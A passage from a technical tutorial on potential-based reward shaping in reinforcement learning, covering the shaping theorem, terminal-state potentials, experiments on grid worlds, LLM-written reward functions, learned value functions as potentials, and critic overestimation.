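Ng and colleagues also showed that the potential-based form is necessary, but only when the designer knows nothing about how the task works. Suppose a shaping reward F does not have this form. Let Φ(s) be minus the shaping reward for stepping from s straight to the end of the episode. Since F doesn't fit this Φ or any other, there must be states s and s′ where the total discounted shaping reward for going from s straight to the end differs from the total for going through s′. Say the direct route earns 0.1 and the route through s′ earns 0.3. In a task where these are the only two routes and the primary reward favours the direct one by 0.1, the shaping reward makes the agent choose the route through s′ instead.

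So every other kind of shaping reward changes the best policy in at least one task, though it may be harmless in the task at hand. In the corridor, any bonus below about 0.21 for a step right leaves "always right" as the best policy, but the designer must know where the steps lead and what the exit is worth to work out this limit. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies.

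### Why terminal states need a potential of zero

The proof relied on the last potential being 0. If it isn't, the agent keeps γⁿΦ(sₙ) at the end of the episode, which depends on where and when the episode ended. Suppose the potential is based on closeness to the goal, and a pool of lava beside the goal has a potential of 0.9. With γ = 0.99, an agent that dies there after ten steps keeps a bonus of about 0.81 even though it never reached the goal. Marek Grześ pointed out in 2017 that episodic tasks therefore need a potential of 0 in every terminal state, good or bad.

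Ending an episode at a time limit is different, because the agent could have continued from the last state. So that state keeps its ordinary potential, and the leftover term is small if the limit is long.

### Shaping as a set of starting values

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that an agent can get the same benefit without any extra reward. It compared two agents that learn action values with Q-learning, a TD method whose target uses the best action value in the next state. One agent receives the shaping reward, while the other instead starts with Φ(s) added to the value of every action in s.

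In the corridor, suppose the shaped agent starts with action values of 0. When it steps right from state 3, its TD error is the shaping reward, 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.12. The unshaped agent starts with 0.6 for both actions in state 3 and 0.8 for both in state 4, so its TD error is also 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.6. Both make the same update, so their action values in each state still differ by Φ(s). Wiewiora proved by induction that this holds as long as the two agents have the same experiences.

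The gap doesn't affect their behaviour either, provided they choose actions by comparing values within a state. Adding 0.6 to the values of both actions in state 3 doesn't change which is better. The usual rules for choosing actions meet this condition, including those that sometimes pick an action at random. Wiewiora therefore recommends setting the starting values instead of changing the rewards when the values are stored in a table. A shaping reward may still be useful in continuous tasks, where starting values are harder to set.

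The equivalence means that a potential is a first guess at the value function. V* would be the ideal guess, since nothing would be left to learn. A value function learned from data could be used instead, though it has complications of its own. A poor potential can slow learning as badly as poor starting values can. Wiewiora cites results showing that, in tasks with a goal to find, the time to first reach it can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the starting values are too low. If they are too high and the task is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially, because every action the agent tries turns out worse than estimated and it moves on to one it hasn't tried.

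### A procedure for designers

1. Choose a potential that rises along routes the agent can actually take. It can measure the distance to the goal or count completed subgoals. If the agent needs a key, for example, the potential could be 0.2 higher while it is carrying the key. Picking the key up then brings a bonus, and dropping it takes the bonus back.
2. Scale the potential to roughly the size of the returns, since it serves as a guess at them. If it is far too small, noise will hide it. If it is far too large, the critic must spend much of its training correcting it.
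3. Set the potential of every terminal state to 0, including failures.
4. Check a closed loop by hand. A lap of L steps from state s should bring a discounted total of (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s). A different result usually means that the program uses the wrong discount or leaves out the penalty for moving away.
5. Run some failed and some successful episodes and add up their shaping rewards. With discounting, the totals should be the same for the same starting state, apart from the small term left at a time limit. Also compare the totals without discounting, because they can reveal a misleading training signal that the theorem does not rule out.

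Choosing the potential is the hardest step. *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues, 2014) compared several potentials on the standard mountain car task, in which an underpowered car must first back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. The agent receives a reward of −1 at each time step. One potential rewarded positions further to the right, which the researchers knew to be misleading because the car must first go left. Another rewarded height.

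Over 1,000 runs of 100 episodes, the average score in the first fifth of training was −785 without shaping, −594 with the height potential and −379 with the misleading one. In the last fifth, the scores were −185, −182 and −290. The misleading potential helped most at first but still lowered the score at the end, although all the learners should reach the same policy in the long run. A designer who stopped the test early would have chosen the worse potential. The agents learned from random driving, so the early gains came from learning faster from the same experiences, not from better exploration.

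### The MiniGrid experiments

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much the choice of potential matters in navigation. They preregistered the study, fixing the conditions, measures and statistical tests before the runs. They used two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. In both, the agent must cross a 9 × 9 grid through the only opening in a barrier. The barrier is a wall in one task and a line of lava in the other, and stepping into lava ends the episode with no reward. Reaching the goal earns a reward of up to 1, with less for slower routes. An episode stops after 324 steps, and the map changes every episode.

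The agent had no memory and saw only the 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 block of squares around it. It learned with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common actor-critic method that limits how much each update changes the policy. The researchers changed only the reward. In one condition the potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and in another, minus the length of the shortest path around obstacles. Both were −1 at the start and 0 at terminal states. The program computed them from the full map, which the agent never saw. Each of the 160 runs lasted three million steps, with ten random seeds per condition.

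The main measure was the area under the success curve, which is 0 for an agent that never succeeds in testing and 1 for one that always does.

| Barrier and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

With lava, the shortest-path potential beat both the straight-line potential and no shaping. Its advantage over no shaping was only just significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499) but clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference. Most late failures without shaping were timeouts rather than deaths, and in 88% of those timeouts the agent had never crossed the lava line. The shortest-path potential rises along the route through the opening, while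 the straight-line potential often rises towards the lava.

With a wall, the unshaped agent already did well, so shaping had little to add and could do harm. The straight-line potential significantly slowed learning with the smaller view (p = 0.002). The shortest-path potential had an even lower average, but its results varied so much between runs that the difference was not significant.

The researchers also tested a bonus that rewards each reduction in straight-line distance but does not penalize an increase. None of the 20 runs produced an agent that learned either task. The trained agents moved in loops in almost every test episode. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including turns, and each lap earns a bonus of up to 0.118. With γ = 0.99, repeating this forever gives a discounted return of about 2.0, while the task reward is at most 1. The potential-based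 version uses the same distances, but its penalty for moving away cancels nearly all of this gain.

### Lava deaths and unexplained loops

Proper potential-based shaping also caused problems, with more episodes ending in lava during the first 500,000 training steps. With the larger view, 22.5% of episodes ended in lava without shaping, compared with 53.3% with the straight-line potential and 28.9% with the shortest-path potential. With the smaller view, the figures were 18.7%, 58.2% and 43.0%, respectively. The analysis of deaths was exploratory, but Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted the increase from the rule for terminal states.

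Every ordinary square has a negative potential, and lava has a potential of 0, so stepping into lava counts as a rise. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava gives a shaping reward of about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives about +0.12. Over a whole episode, the discounted shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never the best policy. But an untrained critic does not yet predict the reward that the agent gives up by dying. Lowering the potential of squares next to the lava did not help, perhaps because it makes the jump to 0 larger and also penalises moving through the only opening. A real robot may therefore behave unsafely during training even if it behaves safely by the end.

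The researchers could not explain one of the failures, in which three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned with the wall and the smaller view. In those three runs, the agent looped until time ran out in almost every episode, while the other seven runs scored between 0.94 and 1.00. The discount was one possible cause. An agent that stays on a square with a negative potential receives (γ − 1)Φ(s), a small positive amount, at every step. Without discounting, these amounts add up, and in the failed runs an episode that timed out collected a total reward of 2.51 to 2.77, compared with 2.11 to 2.14 for one that reached the goal.

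To test this explanation, the researchers added 1 to the potential of every non-terminal square, so that standing still gave a negative shaping reward. Two of ten runs still failed, and average performance stayed well below that of the unshaped agent. This change also penalizes entering the goal, because the potential drops sharply there. For a shortest path of 12 steps, the penalty is 0.92, which nearly cancels the task reward on that step. The accumulated bonus for staying put therefore can't be the whole cause.

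Two other explanations remain untested. A critic that sees only nearby squares may be unable to learn the shaped values, which depend on the agent's position in the whole map. The program also rescaled rewards during training, which could have distorted the shaping signal. Surprisingly, the experiment found no clear evidence that how much the agent sees changes how much shaping helps, but the margins of error were wide.

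Two shaping rewards can therefore affect learning differently even when both leave the best policy unchanged. One may help the agent find an opening while the other leads it into lava. The numbers come from two small tasks and one set of training settings. The shortest-path potential also requires a complete map, and a designer who has one could simply compute the route. This potential makes most sense when a simulator provides the map during training and the agent must later manage without it.

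### When a different goal works better

The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, which is useful only if the agent can get close to that policy. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, argue that an agent with limited abilities may do better by the designer's standards if its goal differs from the designer's. They treat the agent's reward as a set of adjustable parameters. The agent plans with this reward, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters in the direction that increases the designer's reward. This is hill climbing on a policy landscape whose parameters describe a reward, and it can stop at a local maximum.

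In one experiment, a simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three dead-end corridors. Whenever it ate a worm, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor. Food was never more than six steps away, so a bird that planned six steps ahead had nothing to gain from a different reward. At every shorter planning depth, birds that adapted their reward ate more than those that kept the designer's reward. When the adapted reward could include a bonus for visiting places the bird had not seen recently, birds that planned three to five steps ahead reached the best possible performance, but those that planned less did not.

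Short planning alone does not justify giving up the safe form. With a correct model, a potential equal to V* would give the bird the value of the last position in its plan, so even one step of planning would be enough. The case for giving up the safe form is stronger when the agent's picture of the world is wrong or incomplete. In another experiment, the bird's model left out the walls between the corridors. Birds with a fixed reward did badly at every planning depth tested. Those that adapted their reward eventually did as well as possible, but learning took more than ten times as long as with a correct model. Adapting the reward also helped when the bird could see a worm only on reaching it.

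The method worked because every adjustment was judged by the designer's reward. A designer who writes a different reward by hand and never checks it against the primary reward lacks this protection.

### Rewards written by language models

Designers can now ask a language model to write the reward function. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, a description of each task and had it write the reward as a Python program. A PPO agent then trained with it. In a second condition, the language model could revise its program up to three times after short trial runs, using the results and warnings about common mistakes. Each main condition had ten seeds on the MiniGrid tasks. These are the average success rates on four of them:

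| Task | No shaping | Written once | Revised after trials | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The gains were largest in DoorKey and KeyCorridor, which have clear subgoals such as finding a key and opening a door. In LavaGap and FourRooms, agents without shaping did best.

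One of the most common faults was what the researchers call reward flooding, in which small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One program for DoorKey gave 0.02 for each step forward. A hundred such steps add up to 2, twice the maximum reward for the task itself. The agent learned to walk in circles, as in the bicycle example, and succeeded only about 5% of the time. In other cases the language model's code misrepresented the environment, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. These errors disappeared when the prompt described the interface completely.

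An automatic check flagged possible flooding when the average shaped reward was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20%. The check is sensible, but it gave false alarms. In a test with only three seeds, removing it raised success in KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, apparently because it had been prompting changes to rewards that already worked.

It is not clear how much the revisions contributed. When Wang and colleagues gave the language model only the scores from the trials, success fell to 68.6% in DoorKey and 11.5% in KeyCorridor. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes, still without specific warnings, raised it to 87.6% and 70.7%. In a later comparison, the single attempt and the revised version had the same complete instructions from the start. Across two tasks and three language models, including the much stronger Claude Opus 5, none of the six differences was statistically significant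 after correction for multiple tests. Telling the model about typical failures in advance may therefore provide much of the benefit.

The programs could add any reward, so the shaping theorem did not apply to them. A simple alternative would be to ask the language model only for a potential Φ and let fixed code calculate γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ set to 0 at terminal states. The agent would then gain nothing over a full episode by circling for bonuses, though the language model could still choose a potential that leads the agent into a wall.

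## Using a learned value function as the shaping potential

A hand-written potential can mislead the agent, as the mountain car and lava experiments showed. The best possible potential is V*, the value function of the optimal policy. Nobody knows V* before solving the task, but an agent can get rough estimates of it from several sources.

### Why V* is the ideal potential

Shaping subtracts the potential from the value of every state, so the best policy in the shaped task has the value function V* − Φ. If Φ is V* itself, this is zero everywhere. The average shaped reward for a single step is then

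r + γV*(s′) − V*(s)

which is the advantage of the action under the best policy. As in the earlier corridor example, it is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. An agent that compared only its immediate rewards would choose correctly, so it would no longer matter that the primary reward comes late.

An approximate potential also helps. If Φ is within 0.1 of V* in every state, the values left to learn all lie between −0.1 and 0.1.

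In the paper where they proved the shaping theorem, Ng, Harada and Russell suggested V* as a potential. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* that this is circular, because an agent that had V* would already have solved the task. A practical method needs a substitute that is easier to compute.

### A simplified version of the task

One substitute is the value function of a coarser, easier task. Bhaskara Marthi proposed learning potentials from such abstract tasks in 2007, and Marek Grześ and Daniel Kudenko published a version in 2010. In the review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bahrpeyma classes the 2010 method among those whose potential changes with the agent's experience.

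Suppose a corridor has 20 states, which the designer groups into four rooms of five. Crossing a room takes five steps, so with a discount factor of 0.9, each room is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.59 times the next, and the four values are 0.21, 0.35, 0.59 and 1. If these values are the potential, stepping from the third room into the fourth gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0.59 = 0.31, and stepping back gives 0.9 × 0.59 − 1 = −0.47. The potential is flat inside a room, so the agent still has to find each door without guidance, but it gets feedback after five correct steps instead of twenty.

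The simplified task may leave out something important. If the door to the last room is locked and the simplified task has no key in it, the potential draws the agent to the locked door. The best policy is still to fetch the key first, but the agent may take longer to discover this than it would without shaping.

### Recordings of the task

Edwards and Isbell (2019), in *Perceptual Values from Observation*, learned values from expert recordings that contain no actions or rewards. They assume that the last frame shows the goal and is worth 1, and that every earlier frame is worth γ times the one after it. With γ = 0.9, a recording of five frames gets the values 0.656, 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, the same as V* in the corridor. They train a neural network to predict these values from the images, and it can then be applied to images that no expert recorded.

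In one test, the network learned from solved mazes of up to 20 × 20 squares, and its predictions still rose towards the goal in new mazes of 25 × 25. In another, it learned from ten videos of people pouring a liquid. In a new video, its predictions rose as the glass filled.

An agent can use these predictions in two ways. It can treat γV(s′) as the value of an action and always move to the neighbour with the highest prediction, or it can use V as a potential and receive the change, γV(s′) − V(s), as a reward. Edwards and Isbell argue that the first use is riskier because an error in V can trap the agent. If the predictions for the corridor were 0.2, 0.6, 0.3, 0.5 and 1, an agent using the first method could move back and forth between states 2 and 3 forever. With V as a potential, moving back and forth brings no net gain, while the exit still brings the primary reward.

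The change in V must be added to the primary reward. If the change in V were the only reward and the potential were 0 at the end of the episode, every policy would receive the same total.

The case for this trap rests on argument rather than experimental results. Edwards and Isbell tested both uses in CoinRun, a platform game in which the player has to reach a coin, with values learned from 1,000 episodes of a trained agent's play. Over five runs on new, easy levels, both versions learned significantly faster than ordinary reinforcement learning. Harder levels might have exposed a difference between the two. Expert recordings rarely show mistakes, so the network has to extrapolate the values of the states that a beginner visits most.

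### A vision-language model's judgement

A vision-language model takes images and text together, so it can compare two images with a written goal. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, turn such comparisons into a potential. After an initial period of exploration, training repeats these steps:

1. The program picks random pairs of images from the agent's experience and asks the model which image in each pair is closer to the goal.
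2. A second network learns a score for each image. It is trained so that the probability of image i beating image j matches exp(score i) / [exp(score i) + exp(score j)].
3. The program squeezes the scores into the range from 0 to 0.9 and uses them as the potential, with 0 for terminal states. The primary reward for the goal is 1, so reaching it still brings a positive total.
4. The program recalculates the shaping reward of every stored step, and the agent continues to learn.

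Müller and Kudenko used two fairly small models, with 8 and 16 billion parameters, on seven simulated robot tasks. To measure accuracy, they took 100 images per task and asked the models about every pair in both orders. Always choosing the first image would be right 49.5% of the time. The models' accuracy ranged from 75% for opening a microwave to 48% for opening a drawer. The model used on four of the tasks picked the second image at least 80% of the time. This bias adds noise but favours no particular image, because the order is random.

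Over five runs per task, the potential sped up learning in the five tasks where the labels were better than chance and helped slightly in the other two. When the researchers instead added the learned score directly to the primary reward, the score helped about as much in two tasks but interfered with learning in three others. This fits the shaping theorem, which holds even for a misleading potential.

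A further experiment suggests that the model's judgement was not the only source of the gains. The researchers replaced it with labels of known accuracy in a door-opening task and ran each setting 20 times. Agents learned faster when at least 60% of the labels were correct. When every label was wrong, agents did worse than unshaped ones at first, but they still learned the task and eventually outperformed them. Müller and Kudenko suspect that even a wrong potential can make exploration more efficient. A comparison with a random potential would help separate this effect from the effect of real knowledge of the task.

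### The agent's own estimate

The last source is the value function that the agent is already learning. In Bootstrapped Reward Shaping, the potential is the agent's current estimate multiplied by a scale η (eta):

Φ(s) = ηV(s)

Here V(s) is the highest current action value in s. The target for an action value in Q-learning is normally r + γV(s′). With the shaping reward added, it becomes

r + γ(1 + η)V(s′) − ηV(s)

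The estimates now settle at V*/(1 + η) instead of V*, because shaping subtracts the potential from each value. The potential itself settles at ηV*/(1 + η), so a larger η brings it closer to V*. With η = 1, the estimate for state 5 of the corridor settles at 0.5, since the target for stepping out is 1 − 0.5. The ranking of actions stays the same, as it does with a fixed potential.

Adamczyk and colleagues proved that this process converges if the scale is small enough. If two sets of estimates differ by at most d, one round of exact updates leaves them at most (|η| + γ|1 + η|)d apart. For positive scales, this shrinks the difference only if

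η < (1 − γ)/(1 + γ)

The limit is about 0.053 for γ = 0.9 and about 0.005 for γ = 0.99. At the limit, the potential settles at (1 − γ)/2 times V*, which is 0.5% of V* when γ = 0.99, so the proof covers only shaping that is too weak to matter much.

Scales larger than the proven limit worked better in practice. In a 7 × 7 grid with γ = 0.8, where the limit is 0.11, the best scale was about three times as large and cut the number of updates by roughly 20%. On Atari games with γ = 0.99, the best single scale was about 2, some 400 times the limit.

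In the Atari experiment, the researchers trained DQN on 40 games, using seven shaping scales from 0 to 10 and five random seeds per scale. Each run lasted ten million steps. For each game, they picked the nonzero scale with the best average score and compared it with no shaping. The score improved by more than 10% in 21 games and more than doubled in five of them. In six games, even the best nonzero scale did worse than no shaping. The median score across games rose from 45% to 60% on a scale where 100% is human performance.

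Picking the best of six scales after seeing the scores makes the method look better than it is. If shaping had no effect and the average of five runs typically varied by 10%, the best of six averages would still be about 13% above the true average. That could explain some of the smaller gains but not the doubled scores. A designer who has to fix one scale in advance also faces a higher risk of failure than the six failures suggest.

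The reason the method works is less clear. Adamczyk and colleagues show that for TD(0), which predicts only state values, the method makes the same updates as an unshaped learner with rewards divided by 1 + η and a step size multiplied by 1 + η. The method has a further effect on action values. In state 3 of the corridor, the correct action values are 0.81 for right and 0.656 for left. With η = 2, they settle at 0.27 and 0.116. The gap is still 0.154, but it has grown from 19% to 57% of the better value, which may make it easier for a network to rank the actions. An unshaped DQN with a larger step size and smaller rewards would be a useful control.

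### When the potential keeps changing

When an agent uses its own estimates as a potential, the estimates determine the shaping reward, which then changes the estimates. Bahrpeyma finds this feedback loop in many methods but finds no general result about when it is stable.

When the potential changes during learning, the shaping rewards around a loop may no longer cancel. Suppose states 2 and 3 have potentials of 0.1 and 0.5. With γ = 0.9, stepping from state 2 to state 3 gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35. If the potential of state 3 falls to 0.2 before the agent steps back, the return step gives −0.11 instead of −0.41, so the agent gains net reward by returning to where it started. The same mismatch arises when a learner stores shaped rewards and later trains on a mixture of old and new ones. Müller and Kudenko avoid stale rewards by recalculating them after each change in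 the potential. They claim that the optimal policies stay the same, but Bahrpeyma lists that guarantee as unverified.

Another safeguard is to freeze the potential for a while. In *SLOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compute it from a slowly updated target network. They prove that when the potential is frozen, the exact updates converge for any positive scale and the best policy stays the same.

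The proof applies to each frozen period separately, so the estimates can still be unstable from one period to the next. Suppose the scale is 1 and the learner solves the shaped task completely before each refresh. In the first period, state 5 has a potential of 0 and its estimate reaches 1. In the second, the potential is 1 and the estimate falls to 0. In the third, the potential is 0 again, so the estimate keeps alternating between 1 and 0. With a scale of 2, the estimates diverge, running 1, −1, 3, −5 and so on. Updating the frozen copy slowly prevents this. If it moves only a tenth of the way towards the latest estimate at each refresh, it settles at 0.5 for a scale of 1.

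The evidence is mixed on whether to compute the potential from a frozen copy of the value network. In their DQN experiments, Adamczyk and colleagues saw gains only when they computed the potential from the current network, not the target network. Li and colleagues got good results with a target network, but they used a different kind of agent. Both options are worth testing.

### Optimistic values when successes are rare

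SLOPE agents learn a model of the world and plan by imagining short sequences of actions. If no imagined sequence reaches the goal and the predicted values are flat, all the plans look equally good and the planner chooses among them at random. SLOPE therefore trains the agent's reward predictor on shaped rewards, so that some short plans can score higher than others even when none reaches the goal.

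A learned value function works as a shaping potential only if it has a slope. A critic normally learns the average outcome, so if 1 attempt in 100 succeeds, the values along the successful route stay close to zero. SLOPE makes the critic's predictions slightly optimistic by weighting errors by τ = 0.55 when the prediction was too low and by 1 − τ = 0.45 when it was too high.

For a state that leads to success or failure with equal probability, the prediction settles at 0.55 instead of 0.5. The bias grows relative to the correct value over a series of uncertain steps. If the agent needs ten such successes in a row and there is no discounting, the correct value at the start is about 0.001, while the optimistic prediction is about 0.0025.

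Optimism can also make the critic overvalue risky options. It would rate a coin flip at 0.55, above a guaranteed 0.52. The shaping theorem does not prevent this, because SLOPE uses the optimistic critic to evaluate plans as well as to supply the potential. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may encourage risky behaviour in places the agent has not visited.

SLOPE was tested on 20 simulated robot tasks, with five runs per task and 5 to 100 demonstrations for most tasks. On the ManiSkill3 tasks, its success rate averaged 92%. MoDem, a similar planning method that uses demonstrations but no shaping, reached 55%, and DEMO³, which also gets handwritten rewards for completing stages, reached 74%.

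They also trained a real robot arm for about an hour per task, with one demonstration for each of the first two tasks and ten for grasping. A person judged success and stepped in when the robot went wrong. These are the success rates over 20 trials:

| Method | Press button | Push cube | Grasp cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC (no planning) | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| MoDem | 65% | 15% | 35% |
| DEMO³ | 100% | 15% | 20% |
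| SLOPE | 100% | 65% | 65% |

The advantage in pushing is clear. In grasping, SLOPE succeeded 13 times and MoDem 7 times, which could be chance.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the shaping. On two simulated tasks, shaping alone did better than optimism alone. Adding optimism to shaping raised the final success rate on one task and mainly sped up learning on the other. Performance fell when the optimism parameter τ was much higher than 0.55.

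Without demonstrations, SLOPE also learned some tasks on which the unshaped planner earned almost no reward. But optimism can only amplify an earlier success, so the agent still has to reach the goal once by other means.

### A robot that learns from recorded attempts

A learned value function can also guide a robot without adding anything to its reward. *π*0.6* (2025) describes such a system from the company Physical Intelligence. The robot's policy is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. The training method, RECAP, uses the robot's own experience and corrections.

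RECAP trains a separate value network, initialised from a pretrained vision-language model, alongside the policy. It uses this network to estimate the advantage of each recorded action, then labels the action "yes" if the advantage exceeds a threshold and "no" otherwise. The policy learns to reproduce the recorded actions with this label as an extra input. When the robot is working, the policy receives the "yes" label, so it favours the kind of action that led to improvement.

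For example, suppose the value network's prediction rises from 0.6 to 0.8 during a grasp in one recording and falls from 0.6 to 0.4 in another. The first grasp gets a "yes" and the second a "no". The policy can learn from both recordings, whereas plain imitation would copy the bad grasp along with the good one.

The yes-or-no label limits the damage from some errors in the value network. If the network greatly overestimates how much an action helped, the action gets the same "yes" as a modestly helpful one. But if an error pushes a bad action over the threshold, the policy learns to treat that action as good. Earlier work set the threshold at zero for every task and strengthened the label's effect when running the policy. According to *π*0.6*, strengthening it too much can push the robot towards extreme, aggressive movements.

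### Choosing a source

The choice of where to get the potential depends first on whether the agent ever reaches the goal. If it never does, its own estimates contain no information about the reward, so the potential has to come from another source. A designer who has a map or a set of rules can solve a simplified version of the task before training and use the resulting values as the potential. These values are often the easiest to check, because the designer can compare them with known routes.

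Recordings suit tasks where the rules are hard to write down but the steps are easy to film. They should look like what the agent will see, and it helps to include some failed attempts with low values. A vision-language model suits tasks where a single image shows how much progress the agent has made. Before training, the designer can rank a small set of images by hand and ask the model to compare each pair in both orders. If the model agrees with the hand ranking only about 50% of the time, it is doing little better than guessing and won't be much use as a guide.

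Once the agent succeeds occasionally, its own value estimates become useful as a potential and require almost nothing extra. They can also gradually replace another source of potential, because the sum of two potentials is itself a potential. The scale needs testing on each task, since the proven range is too small to be useful and the best scale in one Atari game may be harmful in another. In a fair test, the experimenter chooses the scale on one set of runs, then compares shaping at that scale with no shaping on new runs, measuring both by the primary reward alone.

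## Where local maxima come from and how to detect them

If reward comes only at the goal, V* has no local maximum before the goal. Agents still get stuck because in practice they climb hand-written potentials, imperfect critics and policy landscapes instead of V*. Some also settle for a small reward nearby, which may or may not be a mistake. The score stops rising in all these cases, but they need different fixes.

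### A potential that ignores obstacles

Suppose a grid world contains a U-shaped wall that opens to the left, and the goal is just beyond the closed end on the right. An agent that heads straight for the goal enters the U and stops at the closed end, two squares from the goal. To get around the wall, it must first walk five squares back to the left, and each step increases its straight-line distance to the goal. If the potential measures straight-line closeness to the goal, the closed end is a local maximum.

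Random moves rarely get the agent out of the U. Suppose it normally moves to the neighbouring square with the highest potential, or stays put if none is higher, but one time in ten it picks one of the four directions at random. The chance of a step to the left is then 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, and the chance of five in a row is 0.025⁵, or about 1 in 100 million. Paths that slip back a square and then recover add little to the chance of escape. At 1,000 simulated steps per second, the agent would escape about once a day. If the U were ten squares deep, an escape would take more than 100,000 years.

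This agent never learns. If the potential supplies shaping rewards instead, the critic can correct it, but how easily depends on the potential's sign. Wiewiora showed that shaping has the same effect on a table-based Q-learner as starting its action values at the potential. Suppose the closed end starts at 0.8 and the squares behind it at 0.7, 0.6 and so on. With γ = 0.9 and no reward, the target for pushing against the wall is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the action's value falls and the agent gradually lowers the false peak. If the designer instead uses minus the distance, the closed end might start at −0.2 and the squares behind it at −0.3, −0.4 and so on. The target for pushing against the wall is then 0.9 × −0.2 = −0.18, which is higher than −0.2, so pushing becomes the agent's preferred action.

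### A critic with false peaks

A neural network's predictions for states the agent has never visited can be too high or too low. As with starting values, the agent soon corrects a prediction that is too high by visiting the state, but it avoids states whose predictions are too low and so collects no experience that could correct them. A critic that underrates the only route to the goal can therefore keep the agent off that route for a long time. An agent that trains only on stored episodes can't correct either kind of error.

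Noise can also create false peaks. In 1993 Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz described how Q-learning turns random errors into overestimates. Its target uses the highest of several noisy action values, and the highest tends to be one with a positive error. Suppose four actions are all worth 0, and each estimate is off by +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. The highest estimate is 0.1 unless all four errors are negative, which happens one time in 16, so it averages 0.0875.

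Each update passes this bias back to an earlier state, where new noise adds to it. In a region without rewards, if the noise is fresh at every update, the bias b settles where b = γ(b + 0.0875). The bias is then 0.79 for γ = 0.9 and 8.7 for γ = 0.99, although every state in the region has a true value of zero. A uniform bias would not change the ranking of states, but estimates are usually noisier where the agent has less experience, so a poorly explored dead end can look better than the route to the goal.

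Hado van Hasselt's double Q-learning (2010) keeps two estimates of each action's value. It uses one to pick the best action and the other to estimate that action's value. If their errors are independent, the second estimate is as likely to be too low as too high for the chosen action, so the bias in the example disappears.

*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) showed that actors which follow the critic's slope have the same problem. The proof compares the policies produced by two small updates of equal size, the first along the critic's slope and the second along the true slope. The critic's estimate is at least as high for the first policy as for the second, but the first policy's true value is no higher. So if the critic doesn't underestimate the second policy, it can't underestimate the first, which is the one the agent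 adopts, and it will usually overestimate it.

They checked this with DDPG, a neural-network version of the deterministic policy gradient, on two simulated walking tasks. Its average prediction over 10,000 states was clearly higher than the average return from 1,000 episodes. Using a target network for the second estimate made little difference, because the policy changed so slowly that the two networks gave nearly the same estimates.

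TD3, Fujimoto and colleagues' own method, trains two critics and uses the lower prediction in the target. If each critic's error is independently +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, the lower prediction is 0.05 too low on average, so TD3 tends to underestimate, as *AWD3* (2021) points out. Fujimoto and colleagues consider this much less harmful than overestimation because the policy avoids actions with low predictions and so doesn't spread the error. But an agent that avoids an underrated action may never find out how good it is.

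These are the average scores at the end of training, over ten runs of a million steps. All three versions share TD3's other changes.

| Task | Lower of two critics | Without this step | Double Q-learning instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 | 9,434 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 | 1,774 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 | 3,100 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 | 2,446 |

Taking the lower prediction helped greatly in three tasks and not at all in HalfCheetah. The scores suggest that overestimation hurts performance, but they can't show whether the weaker agents were stuck on false peaks or learning slowly from noisy signals.

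Another of their experiments shows how the actor makes the critic's errors worse. With a fixed policy, the predictions settled at similar values however quickly the target networks changed. When the policy kept learning, fast-changing target networks made the predictions diverge. The actor moves towards actions that the critic overestimates, and the critic then uses those actions to compute its next targets.

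### Accurate heights and wrong slopes

In the earlier steering example, a ripple of at most 0.01 in the critic's predictions reversed their slope. An actor that starts at an angle of 0.1 and takes small steps up the critic's slope drifts back to about 0.083 and stops, although the best angle is 0.3. The critic's predictions have a false peak like this at intervals of about 0.06 in angle.

In *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020) proved that the error in a deterministic policy gradient is at most L/(1 − γ) times the critic's average slope error, where L limits how fast the policy's actions change with its parameters. With γ = 0.99, the factor is 100L. The bound doesn't depend on the error in the predicted values, but ordinary TD learning trains the critic only on values.

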